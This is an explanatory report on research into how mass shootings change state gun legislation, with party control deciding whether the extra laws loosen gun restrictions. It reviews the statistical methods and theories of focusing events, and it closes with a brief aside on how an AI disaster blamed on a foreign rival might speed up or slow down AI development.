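# Why mass shootings are followed by looser gun laws in Republican-controlled states, and whether an AI disaster blamed on a foreign rival could speed AI development

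## State gun laws and the expectation that disasters bring regulation

In the year after a mass shooting, the legislature of the state where it happened considers about 15% more gun bills than it otherwise would. If Republicans control that legislature, it also passes roughly twice as many laws that loosen gun restrictions. These estimates come from *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019), which compared gun legislation across all fifty states between 1990 and 2014 and found no significant change overall in the number of laws that tighten restrictions.

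Legislators in Republican-controlled states did act after mass shootings in those years, mostly by making guns easier to get or carry. Many people expect the opposite, that when a dangerous thing does visible harm, the public takes fright and the government restricts it. This happens often enough to be a reasonable default. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a study of how crises change policy, gives the example of the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A more cynical expectation about guns is that politicians talk for a few weeks after a shooting and then do nothing.

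### Who makes gun law

Federal law sets a minimum by restricting trade in firearms, keeping guns from some people whom Congress considers dangerous, and limiting ownership of certain weapons and ammunition. States decide most of the rest, including who may buy and possess a gun, which guns people may have in which places, how owners must store them, and what training they need. So a state that loosens its gun law usually removes a rule that an earlier legislature added, and the federal minimum still applies.

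Congress seldom changes that minimum. Poliquin, one of the three researchers behind the 1990–2014 comparison, explained why in an article he updated after a gunman killed 19 pupils and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022. He wrote that a major federal bill would probably need the votes of at least ten Republican senators, and that many Republican senators represent voters who oppose gun control. Congress passed a limited bipartisan gun law in June 2022, but states remain much more active in making gun laws.

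Cities have little room to regulate guns because most states have passed preemption laws, which take that power away from local governments. According to the *Local Authority to Regulate Firearms Policy Summary* by Giffords, which campaigns for gun control, Congress has left local gun rules alone with very narrow exceptions, and towns could write their own for most of the country's history. The Trace (2018), a news site about guns, describes much the same change. It counted 43 states that broadly barred local gun laws, including Washington and Maryland, which otherwise have fairly strict rules. Its reporters trace the spread of preemption to a village that outlawed guns in the hope that other places would copy it. Local gun rights groups sued, and the National Rifle Association used the publicity to rally its members behind state preemption laws.

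Some states also punish cities that try to pass their own gun laws. *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, describes a Florida city whose leaders dropped a proposed gun rule to avoid costs that could have reached millions of dollars. But in California, San Diego has banned untraceable guns that buyers assemble at home, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Colorado Allows Tougher Local Gun Laws, Other States May Follow* (2021), and the state has often adopted rules that its cities tried first. Colorado began letting its cities go further than state law in 2021. Very few states generally allow this, however, according to the 2026 list in *Which states allow towns and cities to pass their own gun safety laws?* by the gun-control group Everytown.

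A city therefore usually cannot pass its own gun ordinance in response to a shooting. The decision falls to the state legislature, where most members represent other places and one party usually holds a majority in both chambers.

### Loosening and tightening laws

A loosening law, which researchers also call permissive, makes it easier to buy, own or carry guns. In 2019 Florida passed a law that lets teachers and volunteers carry guns in schools, a year after the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland. A year after a shooting at Santa Fe High School, Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons. Texas went further in 2021, two years after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso, and dropped the requirement that people get a licence or training before they carry a handgun.

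A tightening, or restrictive, law makes it harder to buy, own or carry guns. *Policy Solutions to Address Mass Shootings* (Rocque, Duwe and colleagues, 2021) lists the states that had each of several such laws in 2018. Ten required a background check on the buyer in every gun sale. Eleven had extreme risk protection orders, often called red flag laws, which let police take guns from someone a judge considers a threat. Six banned the sale of assault weapons, a legal category that covers many military-style semi-automatic guns. California's ban is among the oldest, and Luca and colleagues cite research that attributes it to a 1989 massacre in a Stockton schoolyard. Shootings can therefore lead to tighter laws, but the averages from 1990 to 2014 do not show that they do so regularly.

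Many of the 3,199 gun laws the three researchers counted over the period fit neither label. Some tighten one rule while loosening another, and others do something minor, such as changing which official stores certain records.

The labels describe only access to guns, and the evidence on whether a law makes anyone safer is thin. Rocque and colleagues estimated that states requiring a permit to buy a gun had 60% lower odds of a mass public shooting, and that bans on large ammunition magazines were associated with 38% fewer deaths when one occurred. They found no such link for assault weapon bans. Supporters of looser laws present them as protection. Chuck Brannan, a Republican legislator in Florida, defended arming teachers by saying, "It allows the good guys to stop the bad." Brannan saw the new law as a response to the shooting, just as a gun-control advocate would have seen a ban.

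### What counts as a mass shooting

In this report, a mass shooting is an incident in which a shooter kills four or more other people with a gun, outside gang violence or another felony such as robbery. Some studies exclude more cases. Luca and colleagues also required that at least three of the dead be neither relatives nor romantic partners of the shooter, which rules out most family killings, even public ones. For example, they left out a 2006 case in Louisiana in which a man killed his wife and her relatives at a church.

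By that definition, mass shootings accounted for about 0.13% of all gun deaths in the United States between 1989 and 2014, and 0.34% of gun murders. *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* (Gramlich, 2026) reports 44,447 gun deaths in 2024, the latest year with full figures, of which 62% were suicides and 35% were homicides.

Nobody seems to have calculated the 2024 share on exactly the same basis, but Gramlich gives two related counts. The FBI recorded 23 deaths, about 0.05% of the year's gun deaths, in "active shooter" incidents, in which someone is killing or trying to kill people in a populated area. The Gun Violence Archive, an online database, counts any incident with four or more people shot as a mass shooting, even if all of them survive. It recorded 510 deaths, or about 1.1%. Every shooting that kills four people also meets the Archive's definition, so the share under the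 narrower definition is at most 1.1% and probably well below it.

The choice of definition affects the number of incidents even more. *How to Define Mass Shootings* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) applied twelve definitions from research and the press to the same records for 2014 to 2023. The lowest count was 99, for public shootings with at least four dead and no link to a domestic dispute or another crime. Adding family killings raised it to 207, and dropping every condition except the four deaths raised it to 258. Counting the wounded as well gave 4,585. The highest count, 10,580, covered every incident in which someone set out to shoot several people, whether or not anyone was hit.

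Headlines reporting hundreds of mass shootings a year and headlines reporting a record low can therefore both be accurate. Axios' *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025) listed 17 incidents with four or more dead in 2025 up to the start of December, compared with 46 in 2019. That count, which the Associated Press and USA Today keep with Northeastern University, includes killings by any means. James Alan Fox, who manages it, wrote in Northeastern University's *There's no mass shooting epidemic, but fear epidemic is real* that almost 80% of the incidents involve guns, and that 2025 ended with fewer incidents than any year since at least 2006. Because the totals are so small, a few incidents can change a year's figure sharply.

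There is a good case for using the narrow definition in research on legislation. Rocque and colleagues kept the threshold of four deaths because deadlier shootings get more attention, and they wanted the incidents likely to drive policy. This makes the sample small. Luca and colleagues had 169 mass shootings. The longest-running count of public shootings, in Peterson and Densley's *Trends and Recommendations* (2026), lists 198 between 1966 and 2025, with 1,410 deaths, or between 23 and 24 a year.

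Mass shootings would get little response from a legislature that set its priorities by the number of lives at stake, because they kill relatively few people. Luca and colleagues also note that a large response to mass shootings is hard to square with a simple model in which lawmakers only want to reduce gun violence. Mass shootings do attract a great deal of attention, and political scientists have studied for forty years how sudden attention affects policy.

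### Focusing events and policy windows

John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about how some issues reach the government's agenda while others wait for years. Drawing on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy, he argued that officials often don't attend to a problem until something pushes them to, such as a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience.

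Kingdon describes three streams that run through policymaking more or less independently. The first is problems. The second is policy proposals, which specialists and campaigners develop and keep ready, sometimes for many years. The third is politics, which covers which party holds power, what interest groups want and how officials read the public mood. A change in the law becomes likely when someone joins the three, and the period in which this is possible is called a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in a recent restatement of the theory, describe these windows as often fleeting. A disaster can open one by suddenly drawing attention to a problem.

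*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, examines why policy stays fixed for long periods and then changes quickly. They argue that a small circle of officials and interested groups usually runs an area of policy, and keeps control as long as few outsiders are watching. Rising attention, which is mostly critical, brings in new participants and can break the circle's control. Their history of nuclear power also gives reason not to overstate the effect of disasters. They found that the old circle had collapsed and civilian nuclear power was effectively dead by 1974, five years before the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, which many people believe ended the growth of the American nuclear industry.

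In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland turned Kingdon's loose idea into something researchers could measure, using a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms a particular place or community, or reveals the possibility of future harm to it. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at virtually the same time. He included the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. A mass shooting meets every part of this definition.

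The definition does not specify how governments will respond to the event. Birkland at first assumed that an event would make the causes of a problem clearer, so that officials could learn from the failure and correct it. This is close to the common expectation that disasters bring sensible restrictions. More than twenty years later, in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) called his earlier theory "rather mechanistic" and at best incomplete. He now argued that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but that it does not guarantee change or create new policies by itself, and that people attach the proposals they already had to it.

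His own cases support this. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, which included many provisions the political right had wanted for years. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, politicians and journalists blamed easy access to guns, but also video games, music, lax parents and underfunded school programmes. Congress settled on harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security. The nuclear industry told Congress that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island was a success because the plant's back-up systems had worked. A legislator who wants more guns in schools can likewise use a school shooting to argue for them.

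DeLeo and colleagues use school shootings as their example of events that seize attention but do not often change policy, because on a bitterly divided issue each side promotes its own account of the problem. That describes Congress well but, judging by the gun data, seems less accurate for the states. There, one party often has the votes to pass its own proposals while the other side is still arguing, and the resulting laws may be the opposite of those the victims' supporters asked for. The theory allows for this, because a policy window gives every organised group a chance to change the law, including groups that want fewer rules.

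The effect of an AI disaster on policy is uncertain in the same way. Writers on AI risk often discuss a "warning shot", an alarming incident or disaster, short of global catastrophe, that might persuade governments to be more cautious. Suppose that AI did large-scale harm and that officials or the public blamed a foreign rival, rightly or wrongly. Governments might slow or limit the technology, change nothing, or develop AI faster so as not to fall behind the country they blame.

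## How a mass shooting changes the number of gun bills

A state's gun law cannot change until a legislator introduces a bill, so a rise in gun bills is an early sign that a shooting has moved gun policy up the agenda. The measure is crude because a ban on assault weapons and a change to the office that stores permit records each count as one bill, and most gun bills fail. But researchers can count bills the same way in every state over several decades, which would be very hard to do with speeches or private negotiations.

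### Counting bills and shootings

Luca and colleagues searched the LexisNexis legal database by keyword for gun bills in all fifty state legislatures between 1990 and 2014, leaving out resolutions, executive orders and referendums. They found 20,409 bills. Over the same period, 3,199 gun bills became law, or about one for every six introduced. They counted each bill once, in the year it was introduced, even if the legislature carried it over into the next year.

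Those totals include every gun bill from the period, whether or not it followed a shooting. MPR News' *After mass shootings, action on gun legislation soars at state level* (2016) wrongly reported that legislators had proposed all of them "following mass shooting events", which made the response look many times larger than it was.

The researchers counted each state in each year as one observation, for a total of 1,250 "state-years" (50 states over 25 years). The average state-year had 16.33 gun bills, but a few busy legislatures pull up that average, and the median was 10. At least one state-year in twenty had no gun bills, and some legislatures meet only every other year.

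The researchers compiled a list of mass shootings from FBI records, a Stanford University database and press records, leaving out family killings. The list has 169 shootings, which killed 940 people. It starts in 1989, a year before the bill data, because the researchers compared each year's bills with the previous year's shootings. A legislature usually can't respond to a shooting until its next session. About 12% of the state-years, or roughly 150, had a mass shooting.

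### Comparing states that had a shooting with states that did not

Counting a state's gun bills before and after its shooting can mislead, because gun bills may have been rising in every state at the time. Comparing states that had a shooting with states that did not can also mislead, because a large state may have both more shootings and legislators who introduce more bills.

Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons by setting the change in the state that had the shooting against the change over the same period in states that had none. Suppose legislators in one state introduced 20 gun bills in the year before a shooting and 26 in the year after, while bills in other states rose by 13%. Without the shooting, the state would presumably have followed the others and had about 22.6 bills. The estimated effect is the remaining 3.4 bills, a 15% increase over 22.6.

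The method assumes that without the shooting, the state would have changed in step with the others. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before the shooting. But as *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out, groups can move together before an event and still diverge afterwards for an unrelated reason.

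Research on elections shows that comparing places with and without shootings can mislead when those places were already on different trends. Two studies had found that mass shootings raise the Democratic vote share in the counties where they happen, and one put the increase at about five percentage points. Hassell and Holbein (2024), in *Navigating Potential Pitfalls in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, found that shootings tended to happen in counties that were already becoming more Democratic, while other counties were becoming more Republican. When they applied the same kind of model to earlier elections, shootings appeared to affect votes up to 20 years before they took place. When they allowed each county its own trend, the five-point effect shrank to 0.7 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

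An estimate of how shootings affect the number of gun bills could be wrong in the same way if shootings tended to happen in states where legislators were already introducing more bills every year.

### The model

Luca and colleagues used a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, which cannot fall below zero. In its fullest version, the expected number of gun bills in state s and year t is

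exp(αₛ + λₜ + γₛt + β·Shootₛ,ₜ₋₁ + δ·Xₛ,ₜ)

where exp is the exponential function, which turns the sum in brackets into a positive number. The terms are:

- αₛ, the state effect, a constant for each state. It accounts for whatever stays the same there over the 25 years, such as a long tradition of hunting or a legislature that always handles a lot of bills.
- λₜ, the year effect, which all states share. It accounts for anything that raises or lowers the number of gun bills across the country in that year.
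- γₛt, the state trend, which lets each state's bills drift up or down at the state's own rate. This is the same remedy that Hassell and Holbein applied to counties.
- Shootₛ,ₜ₋₁, which equals 1 if the state had a mass shooting in the previous year and 0 if it did not. The coefficient β measures the effect of a shooting.
- Xₛ,ₜ, the controls. These include whether the legislature held a regular session, whether it was the first year of a two-year legislative term, which party controlled the legislature and the governor's office, and figures on age, race, unemployment, income, education, veterans and divorce. The coefficients δ measure how much each control matters.

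The terms add together inside an exponential, so each one multiplies the expected number of bills. Taking the exponential of a coefficient and subtracting one gives the proportional change (*Logs with zeros?*, 2022). The estimate of β is 0.143, and exp(0.143) is about 1.15, so a mass shooting raises the number of bills by about 15%. That is about 2.4 extra bills in an average state, one or two in a state-year with the median number of bills, and nearly six in a state-year with 38 bills, which is among the busiest tenth.

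The direction of this effect is better established than its size. The standard error is 0.069, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the headline figure. The estimate does not appear to depend on including state trends, since the coefficient was 0.145 in a simpler model without them. That is reassuring after what happened in the election studies, but the 2019 paper has no chart of bill numbers in the years just before each shooting, which would have been a more direct check.

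The effect is also small compared with that of the legislative calendar. In the same model, legislatures had almost five times as many gun bills in years when they held a regular session, and about 59% more in the first year of a two-year term than in the second. To check that this cycle was not distorting the result, Luca and colleagues also added up the bills over two-year periods. They found an increase of about 3.5 bills for an average state, but this estimate was less precise and narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. If each of the roughly 150 state-years with a shooting led to 2.4 extra bills, shootings account for fewer than 400 of the 20,409 gun bills.

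By using a Poisson regression, the researchers assume that, without a mass shooting, the number of bills in different states would have changed by the same percentage, rather than by the same number. A rise of four bills is 10% in a state that usually has 40 and 80% in a state that usually has five, so when states start from different levels and bill numbers are changing, at most one of these assumptions can be exactly right. According to *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025), most applications of difference-in-differences would give a different estimate on a different scale. Percentages seem the more natural choice for legislatures of such different sizes, but all of the mass-shooting paper's bill estimates use them, and the researchers offer results from alternative models only on request.

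### Deaths, ordinary homicides and news coverage

When Luca and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no variable for a shooting with the number of people killed, they found that each death raised the number of bills by 2.3%. This estimate is more precise than the 15% estimate, with a standard error of 0.007 on a coefficient of 0.023. Taken literally, it implies about 10% more bills after a shooting with four deaths and about 26% more after one with ten.

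The researchers then compared these deaths with ordinary gun homicides, meaning those outside mass shootings. They put both into one model as rates per 100,000 residents and found that one death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of gun bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides.

The ratio of 125 is very uncertain because the coefficient for ordinary homicides is 0.011 and its standard error is 0.048, more than four times as large. Ordinary homicides may have no effect on the number of bills, in which case the ratio is meaningless. At the upper end of the 95% interval for that coefficient, the ratio would be about 14. Luca and colleagues put the ratio at about 80 in the 2016 draft of the paper.

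The researchers called the comparison imprecise, and their slides on the study describe it as a rough calibration "with lots of caveats". They cautioned that ordinary homicides are less random than mass shootings, so whatever drives them may also affect gun bills directly. The victims also differ, and legislators may be responding partly to who died. It is still fair to conclude that a death in a mass shooting prompts far more bills than an ordinary gun murder does, but the figure of 125 is too imprecise to quote as a measurement.

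News coverage is an obvious explanation for the difference. Luca and colleagues used the Vanderbilt Television News Archive to add up the time that the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news spent on gun stories in the ten days from each shooting. They excluded stories that named a foreign country, to avoid counting war reports, and left out cable news because no data covered the whole period. Gun coverage roughly quadrupled right after a mass shooting and stayed above normal for at least a week. The five shootings with the most coverage were those at Sandy Hook Elementary School, a meeting held by the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, Virginia Tech, a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, and Columbine High School.

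Each hour of network coverage was associated with about 13% more gun bills in the state the following year. When the model included coverage, the coefficient for the shooting itself fell from 0.143 to 0.067 and was no longer statistically significant. A shooting that the networks ignored may therefore have had little effect on the number of bills.

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* says that media attention "translates into more legislative activity". The data can't establish that coverage has this effect, because the shootings with the most coverage were also the deadliest. Legislators might have responded to the number of deaths or the age of the victims even without television coverage. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need shootings of similar severity that got different amounts of coverage by chance, perhaps because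 some happened during a busy week for other news. Studies of how the press affects disaster relief can draw on thousands of natural disasters, but there are only 169 shootings here. Very few of them got close to an hour of coverage. In 95% of state-years the total was about 17 minutes or less, so the 13% figure depends heavily on a few famous cases.

*Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) found that well-publicised shootings led to surges in internet searches, social media discussion and petition signing. This is further evidence that shootings make people pay attention to gun policy. It remains plausible but unproven that this attention leads to more bills.

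### Could something else explain the rise?

The 15% estimate is causal only if nothing else affects both shootings and gun bills. For instance, a recession might make violence more likely and also change what legislators work on.

Luca and colleagues looked for such a factor by trying to predict which states would have a mass shooting in which years. They used 32 variables covering the economy, population, politics and existing gun policy. Only unemployment was a significant predictor, and each extra percentage point raised the chance of a shooting by about 2.5 percentage points. With 32 variables, one or two would usually pass the 5% significance test by chance. Higher unemployment was also associated with fewer gun bills, so ignoring it would have made the effect of shootings look smaller. They controlled for it anyway.

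The number of gun bills in one year did not predict a shooting in the next, which is evidence against the idea that shootings happen where gun politics is already intensifying. Some of the other checks were too imprecise to detect much. For example, states that let people carry concealed guns without a permit had an estimated 16-point higher chance of a shooting, but the standard error was 19 points, so the data fit anything from a large fall to a very large rise. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf 2021) also found that mass shootings are largely random after accounting for population. Hassell and Holbein dispute Yousaf's election results, among others, but their objection concerns voting trends in the counties, not whether anyone could have predicted the shootings.

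The researchers also estimated the effect of fake shootings, which they assigned at random to state-years that had no real shooting, matching how often each state has shootings and how many people usually die. They did this 1,000 times. The real shootings gave a test statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) of 2.07, while fewer than 1% of the fake sets gave more than 1.59. For the estimate based on deaths, the real shootings gave 3.29, and fewer than 1% of the fake sets gave more than 1.93.

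So chance alone would rarely produce an increase this large. Luca and colleagues concluded that their tests do not find effects too readily, but the fake results are lopsided. In more than a tenth of the sets, the fake shootings appeared to reduce the number of bills by a statistically significant amount. A likely reason is that the fakes could fall only in years without a real shooting, which left the real shootings, and the extra bills after them, in the comparison group. That would pull the fake estimates below zero without weakening the case that real shootings raise the number of bills.

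Removing each of the fifty states from the analysis in turn made little difference to the estimate, so no single state or famous case accounts for it. Shootings in neighbouring states had no detectable effect on the number of gun bills in a state.

*Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) shows that regressions with state and year effects can be biased when an event has different effects in different places. The paper covers linear regressions, but a Poisson model may have a similar problem, and the effect of a shooting does seem to vary with the death toll and the party in power. Newer Poisson methods can handle events that hit places at different times, but until someone applies one to these bills, 15% is best read as a rough average.

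### Why the estimate leaves out a nationwide response

Some shootings affect legislatures across the country. After the Aurora and Sandy Hook shootings in 2012, states passed laws tightening gun restrictions at four times the rate of the previous two years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). Ten states had expanded gun rights in the year before the shootings, but only four did so in 2013 and four in 2014. Everytown's *View the Data* also describes a steep rise in gun safety laws after Sandy Hook, and another after the 2017 shooting at a music festival in Las Vegas. These before-and-after counts don't prove that the shootings caused the change, but a national response is the obvious explanation.

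Luca and colleagues' method cannot detect a response that all states share, because the year effect absorbs it. Suppose that Sandy Hook had raised the number of gun bills by 35% in Connecticut, where it happened, and by 20% in every other state. The year effect would absorb the 20%, and the estimated effect of the shooting would be only the extra rise in Connecticut, about 13% (1.35 / 1.20 = 1.125). Comparing neighbouring states with distant ones doesn't help, since a response that is equally strong everywhere would produce no difference between them.

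The 15% therefore measures how much more the state with the shooting responds than other states do. The total effect of mass shootings on gun bills is probably larger, as the researchers suggest, and most of the uncounted part likely comes from the few shootings that are widely remembered.

### Whose bills they are

The average also combines very different results for the two parties. After a mass shooting, the number of gun bills rose by 48% in Republican-controlled legislatures and by 11% in Democratic-controlled ones. The Democratic increase was not statistically significant, but the difference between the parties was. The number hardly changed where control was split.

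These extra bills do not seem to come from legislators who have changed their minds. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, used 15,299 state gun measures from 2011 onwards to score 14,585 legislators' voting records on gun policy. They compared legislators' scores before and after a shooting in their own district, using a method that allows for shootings at different times. Across 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators, the average change was close to zero, and they ruled out an average shift of more than about a fifth of the usual spread between legislators.

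Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five California legislators whose districts had had a mass shooting. One Democrat told them that advocates who fail to act straight after a tragedy lose their chance, because public attention soon moves on. A legislator with that view might introduce more bills after a shooting and still vote as before. This fits the revised account of focusing events that Birkland published in 2019, in which people use an event to promote proposals they already had.

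Luca and colleagues classified measures as loosening or tightening gun restrictions only if they became law. Their 15% increase therefore includes both bills to arm teachers and bills to ban rifles, and doesn't show which kind became more common.

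## Which laws pass, and how party control decides their direction

Luca and colleagues sorted the 3,199 laws by whether they loosened or tightened gun rules, to find out which way policy moved after a shooting. Laws are a better guide than bills to which side won, but they are much rarer, so the estimates are less precise.

### How the researchers sorted the laws

Luca and colleagues hired eight people to read the short LexisNexis summary of each law. According to the researchers' slides on the study, these coders were paralegals found on the freelancing site Upwork. Two coders read each summary and separately labeled the law as tightening, loosening, both, neutral or uncertain.

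The coders' manual had an example of each label. Making it a felony to fire a gun within 1,000 feet of a school counts as tightening, and lowering the minimum age for buying a handgun from 21 to 18 counts as loosening. A law that lets parole officers carry a loaded gun while commuting is neutral, because it does not affect the general public. A law that requires a licence to run a gun show but drops the waiting period for buyers with concealed-carry permits counts as both tightening and loosening. "Uncertain" is for summaries too vague to judge, such as one that mentions only the use of firearms in state parks.

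The coders did not know what the study was about, and the summaries they read left out the state, the year and the party in power. A coder who knew that a law came from Texas in the year after a massacre might have guessed its direction without reading closely. Each batch of 50 laws included five hidden test laws, which the researchers had already labelled from the full text without knowing where or when each law came from. They paid coders a bonus of up to 50% for matching those labels.

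The two coders gave the same label to 52% of the laws. Random choices among the five labels would have matched 20% of the time. Coders matched the researchers' own answers 71% of the time. Some mistakes may have come from the wording. One law raised the penalty for carrying a concealed gun and also deleted a redundant clause, and some coders may have seen "deletes" and concluded that it loosened something too. Another law loosened gun regulation by barring counties from suing gun manufacturers, but "bars" sounds like a restriction.

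Luca and colleagues therefore used only the 872 laws that both coders classified as tightening and the 312 that both classified as loosening, which together make up 37% of the total. The coders disagreed about another 1,518 laws. They agreed that 245 were uncertain, 173 were neutral and 79 both tightened and loosened gun policy.

The remaining labels are fairly reliable. When both coders chose tightening, the researchers' label matched 93% of the time, and when both chose loosening, it matched 91% of the time. Both coders chose the opposite of the researchers' label in none of the 686 paired readings of tightening laws and in 12 of the 562 paired readings of loosening laws.

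The count left out many laws, because pairs of coders recognised only 67% of tightening laws and 60% of loosening laws. If coders miss the same share of loosening laws every year, the estimated percentage change after a shooting is still right on average, but less precise. The researchers found that coders disagreed no more often about laws passed after a mass shooting than about other laws. They also compared 100 laws that coders had disagreed about with 100 that they had agreed on, and found a similar number of minor laws in each group.

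The count of loosening laws is probably too low, however. If 91% of the 312 laws really were loosening laws, and those made up 60% of all loosening laws, then state legislatures passed roughly 470 over the 25 years.

### The estimates for each party

Luca and colleagues used the same kind of regression as for bills, but estimated a separate shooting effect for legislatures under Republican, Democratic and split control. The table shows the percentage changes for the year after a mass shooting, converted from the coefficients in their models with the full set of controls. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

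| | Republican control | Democratic control | Split control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun bills | +49% (+16 to +93) | +11% (−5 to +30) | +1% (−11 to +14) |
| All gun laws | +33% (+9 to +61) | +8% (−13 to +33) | −11% (−26 to +8) |
| Loosening laws | +123% (+34 to +270) | −22% (−63 to +68) | +15% (−41 to +123) |
| Tightening laws | 0% (−37 to +59) | +1% (−24 to +33) | −22% (−53 to +30) |

The researchers give slightly different figures in their text for bills under Republicans (48%) and for all gun laws (32% under Republicans and 7% under Democrats), but the differences are too small to matter.

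Only three of the twelve estimates are clearly different from zero, and all are for Republican-controlled legislatures. After a mass shooting, these legislatures considered more gun bills, passed more gun laws and passed more laws that loosen restrictions.

An estimate can be statistically significant for one party and not the other even when the gap between them is small, so the gap needs its own test. The gap was significant for bills but not for the total number of laws. For loosening laws, it is about 2.2 times its standard error, if the two estimates are roughly independent. That is slightly above the 1.96 needed to pass the usual 5% test, so the parties probably do differ on loosening laws.

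When the researchers ignored party control, the effects mostly disappeared. Across all states, they estimated that a shooting raised the total number of gun laws by about 9% and the number of loosening laws by about 29%, but neither estimate was significant at the 5% level. Someone who looked only at these averages could easily conclude that mass shootings have no effect on gun law.

### What a doubling amounts to

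The coefficient for loosening laws under Republican control is 0.800, with a standard error of 0.259. Its exponential is 2.23, which means the number of loosening laws is 123% higher than it would otherwise have been. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from 0.292 to 1.308, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 270%.

The text of the 2019 working paper puts the increase at 115%, which does not match the paper's own table and may be left over from an earlier draft. UCLA Anderson Review, summarising the version that the *Journal of Public Economics* published in 2020, gives 120%. All of these figures amount to roughly a doubling.

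Loosening laws are rare, so doubling them does not add many. The average state passed 0.25 a year, or one every four years. An increase of 123% on that base is about 0.31 extra laws, or about one for every three Republican-controlled legislatures that meet in the year after a mass shooting. The ends of the interval are about one for every twelve and two for every three. The real number is probably somewhat higher than one in three, because Republican legislatures pass more loosening laws than average even without a shooting and because the coders missed some.

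The number of cases is also small. Republicans controlled the legislature in 34% of the 1,250 state-years, or about 425, and about 12% of all state-years followed a mass shooting. Party control did not predict where shootings happened, so about 50 Republican state-years should have followed one. At the average rate, those legislatures would have passed about 13 loosening laws without the shootings, and with them they passed something like 28. The study's most quoted finding therefore depends on a few dozen laws. The 15 or so extra laws are about 5% of the 312 loosening laws in the data, so most loosening laws would have passed anyway.

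The model estimates that holding a regular session multiplies the number of loosening laws by more than five million. This odd result reflects sparse data. Probably no legislature in the data passed a loosening law in a year without a regular session, so the fitting process kept increasing that coefficient. The problem should not distort the estimate for shootings.

Loosening laws do not seem to account for all the extra laws under Republicans. A 33% rise on the average of 2.56 gun laws per state-year is about 0.8 extra laws, and the laws that coders agreed were loosening make up only about 0.3 of that. Correcting for the loosening laws the coders missed raises their share to nearly 0.5. The direction of the remaining 0.3 or so is unknown, though neutral laws can't account for much of it because there were so few. These are rough estimates based on all-state averages, and the gap could be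 due to chance.

### How well the loosening result holds up

The loosening result is statistically stronger than the effect on bills, with a coefficient 3.09 times its standard error, compared with 2.07 times for bills. When the researchers repeated their test with randomly assigned fake shootings, fewer than 1% of the 1,000 sets gave a ratio above 1.73 for loosening laws under Republicans. The fake results again skewed negative, with more than a tenth of the sets below −1.9, but this would not produce a false increase.

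Leaving out any one of the fifty states barely changed the estimate, so a single state such as Texas cannot account for it. The researchers report similar results when they counted deaths instead of shootings, changed the minimum number of deaths that defines a mass shooting, or dropped the controls. Adding a rough measure of gun ownership, the share of suicides that involve a gun, moved the coefficient only from 0.800 to 0.787.

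The published estimates for loosening and tightening laws do not include a separate trend for each state, though the model for bills does. The omission could affect the results if the Republican-controlled states that had shootings were already loosening their laws faster than other states. However, Luca and colleagues report in their slides that adding state trends left their results unchanged.

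The results for shootings in neighbouring states were less consistent. After a shooting in a bordering state, Republican-controlled legislatures passed about 23% fewer tightening laws, which was statistically significant. They also passed about 43% more loosening laws, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The drop in tightening laws disappeared when the researchers used the wider Census division, a regional grouping of states, instead of bordering states. They made twelve estimates of this kind, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

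### Tightening laws

The study did not find that mass shootings lead to more laws tightening gun control under either party. This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may appear, especially for Republicans. The coefficient for tightening laws under Republican control is almost exactly zero (0.002), but its standard error is 0.236, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% fewer of these laws to 59% more.

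Tightening laws are nearly three times as common as loosening laws, at 0.70 per state-year, so a 59% rise would mean about 0.41 extra laws per state-year. That is more than the 0.31 extra loosening laws the study detected. Republican-controlled legislatures may therefore have passed as many extra tightening laws as extra loosening laws, and the study may have been too small to detect it. The best single guess is still that they passed no extra tightening laws.

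The estimate for Democratic-controlled legislatures is more precise, but the data are still consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the tightening of gun laws after mass shootings to a rise of a third. It would therefore be safer to say that the study did not find an increase than to say, as Poliquin did in 2022, that Democrats do not tighten gun laws more than usual after mass shootings.

Many Democratic-controlled states also pass gun laws in ordinary years, so it is harder to tell whether a mass shooting led to extra ones. MPR News gives the example of California, where the governor signed six gun-control bills after a shooting killed 14 people in San Bernardino in December 2015. The state had already passed 11 gun laws in 2013 and four in 2014.

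The estimates imply that in the year after a mass shooting, the average state would pass about 0.67 laws tightening gun regulation and 0.32 loosening it, or about two to one. Even in Republican-controlled states, the two kinds were probably about equally common. The change after shootings was that those states passed more loosening laws than they otherwise would have. Some summaries, including one in UCLA Anderson Review, say that laws passed after a mass shooting were more likely to loosen gun regulation than to tighten it, which the estimates do not support.

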